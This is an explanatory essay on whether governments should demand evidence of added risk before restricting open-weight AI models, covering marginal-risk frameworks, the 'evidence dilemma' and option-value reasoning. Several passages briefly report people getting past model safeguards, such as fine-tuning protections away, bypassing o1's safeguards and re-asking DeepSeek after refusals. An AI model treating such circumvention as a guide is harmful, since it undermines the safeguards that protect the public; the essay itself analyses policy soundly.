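# The evidence dilemma and the demand for proof of harm before restricting open-weight AI models

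## The case for asking for evidence of added risk first

Some AI developers publish their models for anyone to download, and governments have to decide whether to restrict this. One influential view is that they should wait for good evidence that publication adds to the dangers that would exist without it. Critics answer that waiting is also risky, because nobody can recall a published model. They draw on the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report of January 2025. Policymakers face this dilemma when they must choose between acting on limited evidence, which may prove needless or harmful, and waiting for stronger evidence, which may come too late. The strength of the critics' reply depends on what the demand for evidence requires, and different people have asked for quite different things.

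An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its code and training data are public. The weights are the learned numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the model outputs. Examples include Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it, for instance by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people can use the model only through a service that the developer can monitor, change or withdraw. Users get around the safeguards of closed models with cleverly worded requests, but someone who has the weights can train the safeguards away altogether and pass on the result, and the developer normally won't see it happen.

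Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond a stated baseline, such as what web search, closed models or earlier open-weight models already make possible. A language model may give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but it adds little risk if a web search turns up the same information. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a 2023 policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), presents marginal risk as "the critical question" about proposals to restrict open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it as one approach to judging open releases.

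### Six steps and seven studies

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes the case most fully. Most of its 25 authors worked at universities and non-profit bodies. A few worked at companies with a stake in open models, including Meta, which publishes weights, and Hugging Face, which hosts them. The paper lists these affiliations.

The case begins with the benefits of openness to society. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it may do, whereas people who have a model's weights can set different limits. A hospital can use an open-weight model without sending patients' data to anyone. Scientists need weights to study how models work inside. They also need models to stay available so that others can repeat their experiments, but companies regularly retire closed models. Auditors and journalists can examine an open-weight model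 more deeply than a closed one. Small firms can build on a model they could not afford to train. At early 2024 prices, the computing for the Llama 2 series would have cost around $6 million.

The authors qualify most of this. Tracing the source of a model's biases requires the training data as well as the weights, and cheap models don't reduce a few firms' dominance of the market for AI chips. The authors also concede that the size of the economic benefits is "largely undocumented", and they ask competition regulators to measure it. Evidence is therefore scarce for the benefits of open weights as well as for the risks.

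"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" offers a six-step framework for assessing misuse risks, adapted from threat modelling in computer security. First, the analyst names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The second step is to assess the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm occurs without open-weight models, and the third is to assess existing defences, from spam filters to criminal law. Only then can the analyst look for evidence of marginal risk, by asking whether open-weight models duplicate what people can already do or defeat current defences. Fifth, the analyst considers how easily any new risk could be defended against, since defenders adapt too and may use the same models. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models are expected to improve.

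Spear phishing, or fraud by emails tailored to the victim, illustrates how demanding this standard is. A 2023 study by Hazell clearly identified the threat of low-skilled fraudsters using a language model to write their emails. But easier writing does not necessarily make fraud more successful. Email services and operating systems filter such messages whether a person or a model wrote them, and Hazell did not analyse whether open-weight models help anyone get past the filters. Kapoor and colleagues therefore marked the evidence of marginal risk as absent.

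They scored seven studies in this way, one for each kind of misuse that had come up in the debate, and only the study of child sexual abuse images covered every step. Four of the other six, on spear phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, had no evidence of marginal risk. The disinformation study showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write but left out the cost of distributing it, which is probably the larger expense. The biological weapons study did not compare the model's help with what is available on the internet.

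Kapoor and colleagues caution that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but it cannot show on its own that open-weight models raise the risk. They also did not require a study to compare open-weight models with anything else before including it, so some of the seven studies scored poorly for lacking a comparison their researchers never intended to make. The result describes the state of research in early 2024 and does not establish how large the risk is. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically measure models against baselines.

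### Two test cases, two verdicts

Kapoor and colleagues then applied the framework, first to the automated search for security flaws in software. Attackers had been doing this for years without language models, using fuzzing tools, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks, and free kits such as Metasploit. Attackers have a natural advantage because they need only one flaw while defenders must close them all, but defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report bugs and protect a system in several layers.

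The authors judged the marginal risk low. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search for software flaws with an open-weight model. Closed models did not seem much safer, because programmers routinely ask chatbots to find flaws in code, and a company that monitors its service cannot easily tell an attacker from a defender. When given the same code with a known flaw, the closed ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 both found it. Language models were also helping defenders extend the coverage of their own fuzzing tools.

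That verdict is now out of date, because capabilities have changed greatly and the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones has narrowed considerably, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The framework allows for this. Kapoor and colleagues stated their assumptions, including that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. A finding of low marginal risk no longer stands if its assumptions fail, so someone has to check whether they still hold.

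The other case was sexual images of real people, made without consent. This harm was also widespread before open-weight models. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open-weight image generators added to the risk because users could fine-tune them to depict a particular person, then share the altered model with others who had no technical skill. Users also easily circumvented Stable Diffusion's filters, whereas the developer of a closed generator can enforce a block on such requests.

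Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk of open models was considerable for non-consensual intimate images. They cited incidents with real victims, including one involving teenage girls in a Spanish town. Defence also looked hard, because many of these models run on a phone or laptop and nobody can stop them spreading. Kapoor and colleagues recommended action against models specially tuned to make such images, and against distribution of the images themselves.

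### What would count as enough

The paper therefore recommends that governments first fund independent research into the risks. Once that research has reduced the uncertainty about a particular misuse, and "if the marginal risks are shown to be significant enough to warrant concern", governments can consider further interventions, such as strengthening the systems that attackers target without restricting the model weights.

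Supporters of asking for evidence first argue that if the dangerous information is already on the web, withholding a model sacrifices the benefits of openness without reducing the danger. If the main obstacle to a biological attack is the laboratory work, controls on that work may do more good. Some rules also burden open-weight developers far more than other developers. For example, a duty to answer for what users do with a model is hard or impossible to meet for a company that cannot see its users.

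This standard can be met before anyone is hurt. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 which found that language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. If the studies had found a significant increase, that would have been evidence of added risk without any attack having taken place. The study of child sexual abuse images found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of such material on the forums it examined. Part of its case for marginal risk was a prediction that a surge of lifelike fakes would burden the investigators who have to find real children. Kapoor and colleagues accepted that as clear evidence.

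The paper acknowledges three limits to its framework. The framework has no method for weighing the marginal benefits of a release against its marginal risks, or for counting what is lost if a developer does not release, so an official who has followed every step will know more about the danger but still lack a rule for deciding. It covers only risks that someone has thought of, and leaves out what the paper calls "unknown unknowns". And some remedies need cooperation that no risk assessment can bring about, such as an image model's developer working with social media companies and the sites that host altered versions. The paper also sets aside as speculative any scenarios in which AI systems take control from people. These omissions are sizeable for anyone who would use the framework as a complete test for whether to permit a release, which the paper says it is not.

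### The demand enters policy in 2024

The US government adopted the idea of marginal risk that July, in a report on open weights that President Biden had ordered from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a risk as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from closed models, the risk from other technology, including smaller AI models, and the risk from weights already in circulation. But NTIA warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another.

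NTIA found the evidence too weak to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised against restricting weights for the time being, partly because a ban would cut off a source of evidence. It recommended that the government gather evidence, through compulsory audits if appropriate, and compare it with thresholds for each risk. The government should also watch closed models for signs of what open-weight models will soon be able to do, and keep the power to restrict access if the risks came to substantially outweigh the benefits. The agency conceded that the decisive evidence might arise only after a dangerous model had been released. Its remit covered models with at least 10 billion weights, which excluded the smaller image generators behind the best-documented harm.

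The other prominent calls that year concerned AI regulation in general. In September, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They did not say which policies are highly committal or how high the standard is. In the meantime, they wanted research on marginal risk, transparency requirements for advanced models, perhaps a public registry, and an early warning system combining laboratory tests with reports of real misuse. They expected significantly riskier models in the near future.

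Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), who argue against setting the evidentiary bar too high, report in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that five of the article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded firms such as Databricks and Together.ai. A note added in October 2024 acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without saying what they were. The omission is a reason to read the article with some care, though the transparency rules it supports would place requirements on those firms.

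Five days after the article appeared, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety tests from companies building models that cost more than $100 million to train. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign against the bill by the technology industry. In his veto message, Newsom wrote that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but also that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". Much of his complaint was that the bill selected models by size and cost, when smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. In a statement published by the California State Senate, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, rejected any implication that it lacked an empirical basis. Newsom had no AI products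 to sell, but he noted that his state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

The broadest version came in December from Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) argued that the United States should depart from its existing rules for computer systems only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI". He pointed to past fears that had come to little, such as the 2019 worry that OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. He credited the idea of marginal risk to leading academics but defined it more narrowly, as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental shift in policy, whereas Kapoor and colleagues count any increase over the baseline. A model that made an old kind of fraud ten times as common would add marginal risk in their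 sense but might add none in his. He also left out the transparency rules and early warning system that Bommasani and colleagues wanted in place during the research, so his proposal would have governments wait for evidence without giving companies any new duty to produce it.

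## What the International AI Safety Report says

A month after Casado's essay, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) named the difficulty facing any policy of waiting the "evidence dilemma". Governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, had agreed to support a scientific review of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired it. Ninety-six experts contributed, including advisers nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. They considered evidence published before 5 December 2024. The report recommends no policies and largely leaves out the benefits of AI, which anyone deciding about a release also has to weigh.

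### The dilemma and two partial remedies

The International AI Safety Report sets out the evidence dilemma in its key findings. AI sometimes advances quickly and unexpectedly, so policymakers will often have to weigh benefits and risks without much scientific evidence. If they act early, their measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary". Waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible", for instance if a sudden leap in capabilities brings new risks. The passage does not rank these two errors by likelihood or severity, so anyone who uses the dilemma to argue for early action has to supply that ranking.

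According to the report, waiting is dangerous because the faster a risk emerges, the harder it is to manage by reacting to it. The executive summary gives the example of students cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. Another example came between the end of writing and the report's publication in January, when OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3. They included a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio had thought out of reach. He added a note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts finished writing. He also cautioned that there was no evidence yet of o3's effects in the real world.

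The report describes two approaches that may reduce the dilemma. In the first, a company or government decides in advance what it will do if a particular sign of danger appears. For example, one AI company had promised to add extra layers of defence as soon as it found that a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or use weapons of mass destruction. This approach avoids needless precautions because the measures take effect only when there is evidence of danger.

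The alternative is to require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. A lack of evidence then delays the release, whereas under a policy of waiting it delays the safeguard. Both approaches depend on good tests, and Bengio and his co-authors thought the existing tests were inadequate. Users had bypassed the safeguards of o1, o3's predecessor, within days of its release.

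### Open weights and the tolerable level of risk

The report's section on open-weight models says that once the weights are public, nobody can withdraw all the copies. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can still get it. Even the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, fits on a USB stick. If an open-weight model has a flaw, its developer can only publish a corrected version and hope that people adopt it, whereas the developer of a closed model can fix the flaw for every user at once.

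The same section reports a "high-level consensus", formed since May 2024, that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk. It cites three policy documents: the NTIA report, one from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and one from Demos, a British think tank. Elizabeth Seger of Demos, who belonged to the report's writing group, co-wrote the last two. This is a fairly narrow basis for a consensus, and the agreement is about method. Bengio and his co-authors observed that most research did not measure the marginal risk of open models.

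The report also says that companies or regulators must set a stable level of tolerable risk before anyone can use marginal risk. Otherwise they may end up in a "boiling frog" scenario, in which a long series of small increases in risk leads to a danger that nobody would have accepted in one step. This can happen if the baseline includes the models already in circulation, because every release then raises the baseline for the next one.

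If each release raises the risk of some misuse by 5% over the previous release, the risk after *n* releases is 1.05 to the power *n* times its starting level.

| Number of releases | Increase over the previous release | Risk as a multiple of the starting level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.05 |
| 5 | 5% | 1.28 |
| 10 | 5% | 1.63 |
| 15 | 5% | 2.08 |
| 20 | 5% | 2.65 |

If each of twenty releases raises the risk by 5%, an official who approves every release that adds less than 10% will approve them all, and the risk will end at about 2.65 times its starting level. An official who had set a limit of twice the starting level would refuse the fifteenth release, although it adds the same 5% as the others. The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured such a figure, and a model that adds nothing to what people can already do leaves the risk unchanged.

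A fixed limit also has a weakness. If it blocks the fifteenth model, the first fourteen remain available, so the risk stays at 1.98 times its starting level. The risk will still rise if a developer elsewhere publishes an equivalent model.

The report points out that better defences can offset the increases. If defenders reduce the risk by 5% after each release, it is about 5% below its starting level after twenty releases. If they reduce it by only 3% each time, it still rises by about 44%. The outcome therefore depends on how well defences keep pace with releases. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says there is little concrete evidence that most measures for making society more resilient work against AI risks.

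Nobody had met the condition about tolerable risk when the first edition appeared. Its key findings list sensible risk thresholds among the questions researchers still wanted to make progress on. At the time, developers often decided for themselves how much risk to accept.

### An argument the report does not make

The 2025 report does not use the evidence dilemma to argue for restricting open weights. It does not mention open weights when it states the dilemma, or the dilemma in its section on open weights. Its example of how waiting could make mitigation impossible is a sudden leap in capabilities, whereas critics of the demand for evidence are concerned about copies of the weights that nobody can recall. These critics can cite the report for both the dilemma and the impossibility of recall, but the argument from those points to restricting releases is their own. Bengio and his co-authors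 wrote that there is "no single correct answer" on regulating open-weight models and that governments with different priorities will reach different conclusions.

The list of contributors helps explain this restraint. The writing group included Rishi Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor, who led the 2024 paper on marginal risk, and Stephen Casper, who is on the other side of the debate. The senior advisers included Arvind Narayanan, who also co-wrote the marginal risk paper, and Percy Liang of Stanford, who co-wrote a related article on governing open models. Meta and Hugging Face were among the companies that reviewed the text. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the chair or any other individual who worked on it, so neither side can treat a contributor's name as an endorsement.

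### What changed in 2026

The second edition was published in February 2026 with the stated aim of helping policymakers through the evidence dilemma. Bengio and colleagues changed the wording slightly, and now write that early action may be "ineffective or even harmful" and that waiting may leave society vulnerable. They no longer warn that waiting could make mitigation impossible, so this edition gives somewhat less support to early action than the original did.

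The new edition also gives two reasons why evidence is scarce. First, the science is immature, and tests often fail to predict how a model will behave in use. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as before on standard tests. Second, developers keep much of what they know private, including what data they used and what safety problems came up during development.

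Market pressure and slow lawmaking make the evidence dilemma worse. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, while much of the harm from a bad release falls on other people. Major laws usually take years to draft and put into effect, but the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month.

This diagnosis counts against proposals such as Casado's, because some of the missing evidence already exists inside the companies and waiting won't make it public. But the diagnosis also gives supporters of open weights an argument. Bengio and colleagues note that open releases may let more researchers study highly capable models, which would ease the shortage of evidence.

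The second International AI Safety Report is blunter about open weights than the first. The first edition called the release of a model with potential for malicious use "generally not reversible", while the second says that open-weight releases are irreversible. Where the first described a "high-level consensus" on marginal risk, the second describes "one approach", which is complex in practice. It still warns that small increases in risk can add up. The report leaves open whether open-weight models should face special requirements or receive special exemptions, but it says that developers should not release them without evaluating the risks, including what a model can do after someone fine-tunes it to remove its protections. This advice is unusually direct for a report that recommends no policies, though it is addressed to developers and does not ask for government restrictions.

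Bengio and colleagues still found no established way to check a developer's decision about acceptable risk before a release. Some companies also define acceptable risk in terms of marginal risk, so what they will accept depends on what other models already make possible. Such a limit rises whenever a rival publishes a more dangerous model, so it cannot serve as the stable level that the first edition called for.

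### Two uses of the dilemma

Governor Newsom asked for expert advice on AI policy in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was published in response in June 2025. It quotes the evidence dilemma at length and concludes from it that California should create more sources of evidence, including public disclosure by developers, access for outside researchers, and a system for reporting harm once models are in use. Bengio and Narayanan reviewed the draft.

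Bommasani and colleagues also recommend that policymakers focus on marginal risk, so they saw no conflict between marginal risk and the dilemma. Their baseline is the level of risk that society is accustomed to from earlier technologies, such as search engines. This partly avoids the boiling-frog problem. The twentieth model in the example above shows an increase of 165%, instead of 5%, when risk is measured against a fixed point before the first release. But people can become accustomed to AI risks too, so the baseline can still rise.

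The California report takes a broad view of what counts as evidence. It accepts simulations, comparisons with historical cases and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. It points out that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without watching one explode. The final version, from June 2025, found that the case for concern about AI helping novices with weapons had grown stronger since the March draft. In that time, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that they were needed.

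Google DeepMind had used the dilemma to defend earlier action. In April 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which set out the company's plans for artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. For most risks they favour "observe and mitigate", in which the developer releases a technology in stages, watches for problems through monitoring and incident reports, and adds safety measures aimed at the problems that occur. They warn that premature regulation often backfires, and cite airline deregulation, which brought economic gains without making flying less safe.

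Shah and colleagues reject this strategy for severe harms, which they define as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They cite the Manhattan Project as a precedent. Its scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by theoretical analysis because a test could have been fatal. Shah and colleagues accept that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, and that some of the research behind them may prove unnecessary.

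To keep that cost down, they prepare now for dangers that foreseeable capabilities could bring and defer more speculative ones until there is more evidence. Deferring these assumes that capabilities will not jump far ahead without a comparable jump in computing power and research effort. If that assumption is wrong, a deferred danger could arrive before defences against it are ready.

The paper covers one company's technical plans and leaves society to decide which harms count as severe. Its measures against misuse include monitoring users, limiting who can reach dangerous capabilities and protecting the weights from theft. These measures suit a company whose leading models are closed. Even the milder strategy of observing and mitigating depends on the developer being able to tighten the safeguards after seeing what goes wrong. A developer who has published the weights can't do that for copies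 people have already downloaded.

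## Why irreversible release changes the case for waiting

Critics of the demand for evidence start from this loss of control. Their argument has four premises:

1. Evidence of severe misuse may come only after a release.
2. Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights.
3. A government can lift a restriction later.
4. The possible harm is large.

They conclude that a government should need less evidence to delay a release than to ban it permanently. This conclusion does not imply that any particular model is dangerous or specify how much less evidence is enough.

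### The value of keeping a choice open

The reasoning comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. If a government preserves the land and later learns that few people care about it, developers can still build there. If it allows building first, it can't restore the wilderness after learning that people valued it highly. Preservation therefore has extra value because it lets the government act on what it learns. An OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis calls this quasi-option value, often shortened to option value, and credits it to Arrow and Fisher and to the economist Claude Henry, who also published in 1974.

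Option value exists even for someone who is indifferent to risk and cares only about the average outcome. But it requires an opportunity to learn more before taking the irreversible step, so a delay in which nobody learns anything has no option value.

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied the idea to regulation. He argued that regulators who face an irreversible loss of unknown size and likelihood should be willing to pay something to stay flexible. They may never use the option, just as an investor who buys the right to purchase a share at $50 in six months may let it lapse. Sunstein also warned that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only forwards. If a government delays an oil project by five years, nobody has the oil during those years. People also go without the benefits of an AI model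 while its release is delayed, so regulators have to weigh the permanence of a release against the losses from delay.

### An invented example

Suppose a model would bring 10 units of benefit a year for ten years, with a 5% chance that it would also do 100 units of harm a year for as long as people can get it. A one-year study would settle whether it is dangerous. These figures are invented to show the logic.

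If the developer can withdraw the model after the first year, releasing it now brings 10 in benefit that year, minus an expected harm of 5 (a 5% chance of 100), for a net of 5. There is a 95% chance that the study then clears the model, allowing another 90 in benefit over nine years, which adds an expected 85.5. The total is 90.5. Waiting for the study before release gives up the first year's net benefit of 5 and leaves 85.5.

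If the developer cannot withdraw the model, releasing it now brings a benefit of 100 over ten years and an expected harm of 50 (a 5% chance of 1,000), for a net expected value of 50. The delay is still worth 85.5.

| | Release can be withdrawn after a year | Release cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 90.5 | 50 |
| Delay until the study is finished | 85.5 | 85.5 |

The evidence of danger is the same in both columns, but the better choice differs. With the other figures held fixed, delaying is better than a reversible release only if the chance of danger is above 10%, but it is better than an irreversible release if the chance is above about 1.1%.

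In the example, a delay also requires less evidence than a ban. Without a study to wait for, a permanent ban would be better than an irreversible release only if the chance of danger were above 10%. An official who puts the chance at 5% therefore has enough evidence to delay the model but not to ban it.

### Does the evidence come too late?

Open-weight image generators are the clearest case of severe harm documented after release. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Stephen Casper cites a finding by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, that people who generate images of child sexual abuse prefer open models because these run offline, where moderators can't intervene.

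For language models, though, closed models can give an early warning. Salvatore Sanfilippo, an Italian programmer who writes as antirez, points out that developers publish open models only after similarly capable closed models have been available as a service for some time. If a closed model causes trouble, governments may learn of it before an open equivalent exists.

The warning period is short, at least for cyberattacks. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on simulated company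 networks, including one with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On these networks, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

Some observers think these figures overstate the open models' abilities. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark took the wider gap on the long attacks as a sign that open models cope less well with unfamiliar problems. Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose leading models are closed, but journalists reached similar conclusions about another Chinese model, Kimi K3. It came close to the best American models on published tests in July 2026, and its developer promised to publish the weights. After a week of use, Semafor judged it far behind the top models at finding security flaws and said that Chinese open models did not yet seem capable of much damage. AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence than its results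 on the short tasks, and it tested only cyber skills.

A closed model's record is also an imperfect guide to what harm an open one might do, because a year without incidents may only mean that the closed model's safeguards worked. AISI found that the open models' safeguards barely hindered its testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again. It also cost $0.28 per task, against $12.50 for a closed model of similar ability, on tasks that both solved every time. Evidence may therefore still come too late, but a government that watches closed models closely will have some of it sooner.

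### Is open release the only irreversible step?

Supporters of open weights largely concede that a release is permanent. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by technology companies and dated 24 July, urges American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It also acknowledges that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signers, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI.

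A developer can withdraw access to a closed model after release. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because it feared that hostile users could get round the safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the company suspended access for everyone. An order could not have cut off access in this way if the weights had already been on thousands of private machines.

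Closed weights can also leak. Antirez argues that leaks are a greater danger than releases, since even the largest model is only a few terabytes and a single insider could copy it. Unlike a release, a leak may happen before anyone has finished testing the model. This is a good reason to guard closed weights, but it does not make publication safer, because developers can reduce the risk of a leak, while publication is certain to give other people the weights.

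A harm such as a pandemic is permanent even if the model behind it is closed. Suppose a dangerous model in the example does all 1,000 of its harm in the first year. Releasing now is then worth only 45.5, even if the developer can withdraw the model afterwards, so waiting is better for both open and closed models. In such cases the argument supports caution before any release. With open weights, however, nobody can shut the model off after the first incident to prevent another.

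### What if a rival releases the same thing?

The strongest practical objection to waiting is that delaying one model achieves little if someone else publishes its equal. If a rival is certain to release an equivalent open model after a year, delay in the example is worth only 45, less than releasing now, because the rival's model does the harm even though the study reveals the danger. Delay is better only if the chance of a rival release is below about 88%.

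Such rivals were easy to find in 2026. Lawfare reported that Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the day after the US government's order to Anthropic. The model's licence lets any business download and run it. Z.ai must have built the model before the order, so the order didn't cause its development, but the release shows that American restrictions cannot keep capable open models off the market. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) describes Chinese developers as the global default for open weights.

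The value of delay depends on how far ahead the delayed model is. If the rival is certain to catch up but needs three years, delay is worth 54, which is slightly better than releasing now. A developer several years ahead could gain useful time by waiting, but one whose model is no better than existing open models has little reason to hold it back, since releasing it adds hardly any risk. The gap of four to seven months that AISI reports suggests that few developers have a lead of several years in cyber skills, although AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

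Critics of early release can also answer that the rival's behaviour is not fixed. If every developer releases because it expects the others to, the expectation comes true. In the example, they end up with 50, when they could have had 85.5 if they had all waited for the study. A rule that binds every developer would solve this, but it would have to cover China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted in a July 2026 post on the company's website that safety testing would need to be global. He thought China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because it also has an interest in preventing them. No such agreement exists yet, and until one does, the argument that rivals will release anyway is strong against any restriction that covers a single country.

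### Will the restriction be lifted, and who gains from it?

The argument assumes that a delay ends when the evidence comes in. The order against Anthropic's models partly supports this, since the US government lifted it on 30 June, less than three weeks after imposing it. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the company had agreed to steps to limit cyber misuse. But Anthropic was worth nearly a trillion dollars and could negotiate directly with the government. A university laboratory that wanted to publish its weights would have much less influence. Officials can also withdraw an order far more easily than a legislature can repeal a law.

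Laws are hard to undo, which is a reason to regulate cautiously. Dario Amodei had used a similar argument to propose transparency rules first and stricter ones once there was more evidence. *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argued that this looked naive because governments move slowly and Amodei himself forecast that very powerful AI was only a year or two away.

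In the example, delay is still better than immediate release if there is less than about a 42% chance that political failure makes the temporary restriction permanent even though the study finds the model safe. Immediate release would also have been better if the restriction ended eventually, but only if it lasted more than four years in total. These margins shrink if the chance of danger is smaller. At 2%, for instance, releasing now is worth 80 and delay 88.2, so a 10% chance of permanence is enough to make releasing now the better choice.

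A restriction is more likely to become permanent if powerful firms profit from it. The signers of the industry letter argue that open weights create competition among developers, chipmakers and cloud services, and that relying on a few closed models leaves society with a few points of failure. Anthropic did not sign. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, critics including White House adviser David Sacks accused the company of using safety to protect its business. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that he had never aimed to shield American companies from competition.

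Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon can sell access to open models they didn't train. OpenAI and Google signed the letter although most of their best models are closed, so a company's business model does not reliably predict its position. The argument about concentration is sound whoever makes it. It matters mainly for how a government designs a delay, because incumbents would find it harder to keep a restriction in place if it expired unless officials renewed it with new evidence. A similar proposal from the Manhattan Institute would exempt AI companies from antitrust law so they could cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

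Hasty releases could also lead to a permanent restriction. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* warns that a single serious misuse could end openness altogether. Someone who wants open weights to remain available in the long term therefore has their own reason to accept some delays.

### Defenders need the models too

The letter's signers argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to find and fix weaknesses. Antirez gives the example of volunteers who maintain open-source software. Unless a company admits them to a special access programme, they can't find all the bugs the best models would reveal, while determined attackers can train an open-weight model to find bugs.

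Amodei doubts that wide access always favours defenders. He worries that future models may help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Software is different because a maintainer can often release a fix within days, though users may be slow to install it. The balance between attack and defence therefore has to be judged separately for each kind of misuse.

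Developers can sometimes give defenders access to a model without publishing its weights. Anthropic first gave Mythos to a limited group through a programme called Project Glasswing, and later released Fable, a version with more safeguards, to the public. This let selected defenders start work before everyone else had the model. But one company chooses who counts as a defender, and it may leave out the volunteers antirez has in mind.

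A broader version of this reply concerns resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand misuse whichever models are available. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and argue that it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protections that do not depend on restricting access. All three worked on the 2024 paper on marginal risk.

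If defences can end the harm, an irreversible release does less damage, even though the copies remain. In the example, if defenders could stop all the harm within two years, releasing now would be worth 90, more than delaying. If they needed three years, it would be worth 85, slightly less than delaying.

Delay and resilience can complement each other, however. AISI describes the gap between open and closed models as preparation time for defenders, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that slowing change can give people valuable time. A few months' delay is worth more if people use it to repair software or stock vaccines. If nobody uses it to prepare and researchers learn nothing in the meantime, the delay only postpones the same release.

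### Precaution and doubtful probabilities

Sunstein, who defended giving something up to keep options open, is also a well-known critic of precaution. His paper *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) attacked the view that governments should regulate whenever a harm is possible, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. Since regulation carries risks of its own, this rule forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. Long trials of new medicines protect patients from dangerous drugs but also keep useful ones from people who might die without them. Antirez similarly argues that if governments slow AI down, its medical discoveries may come too late for some patients.

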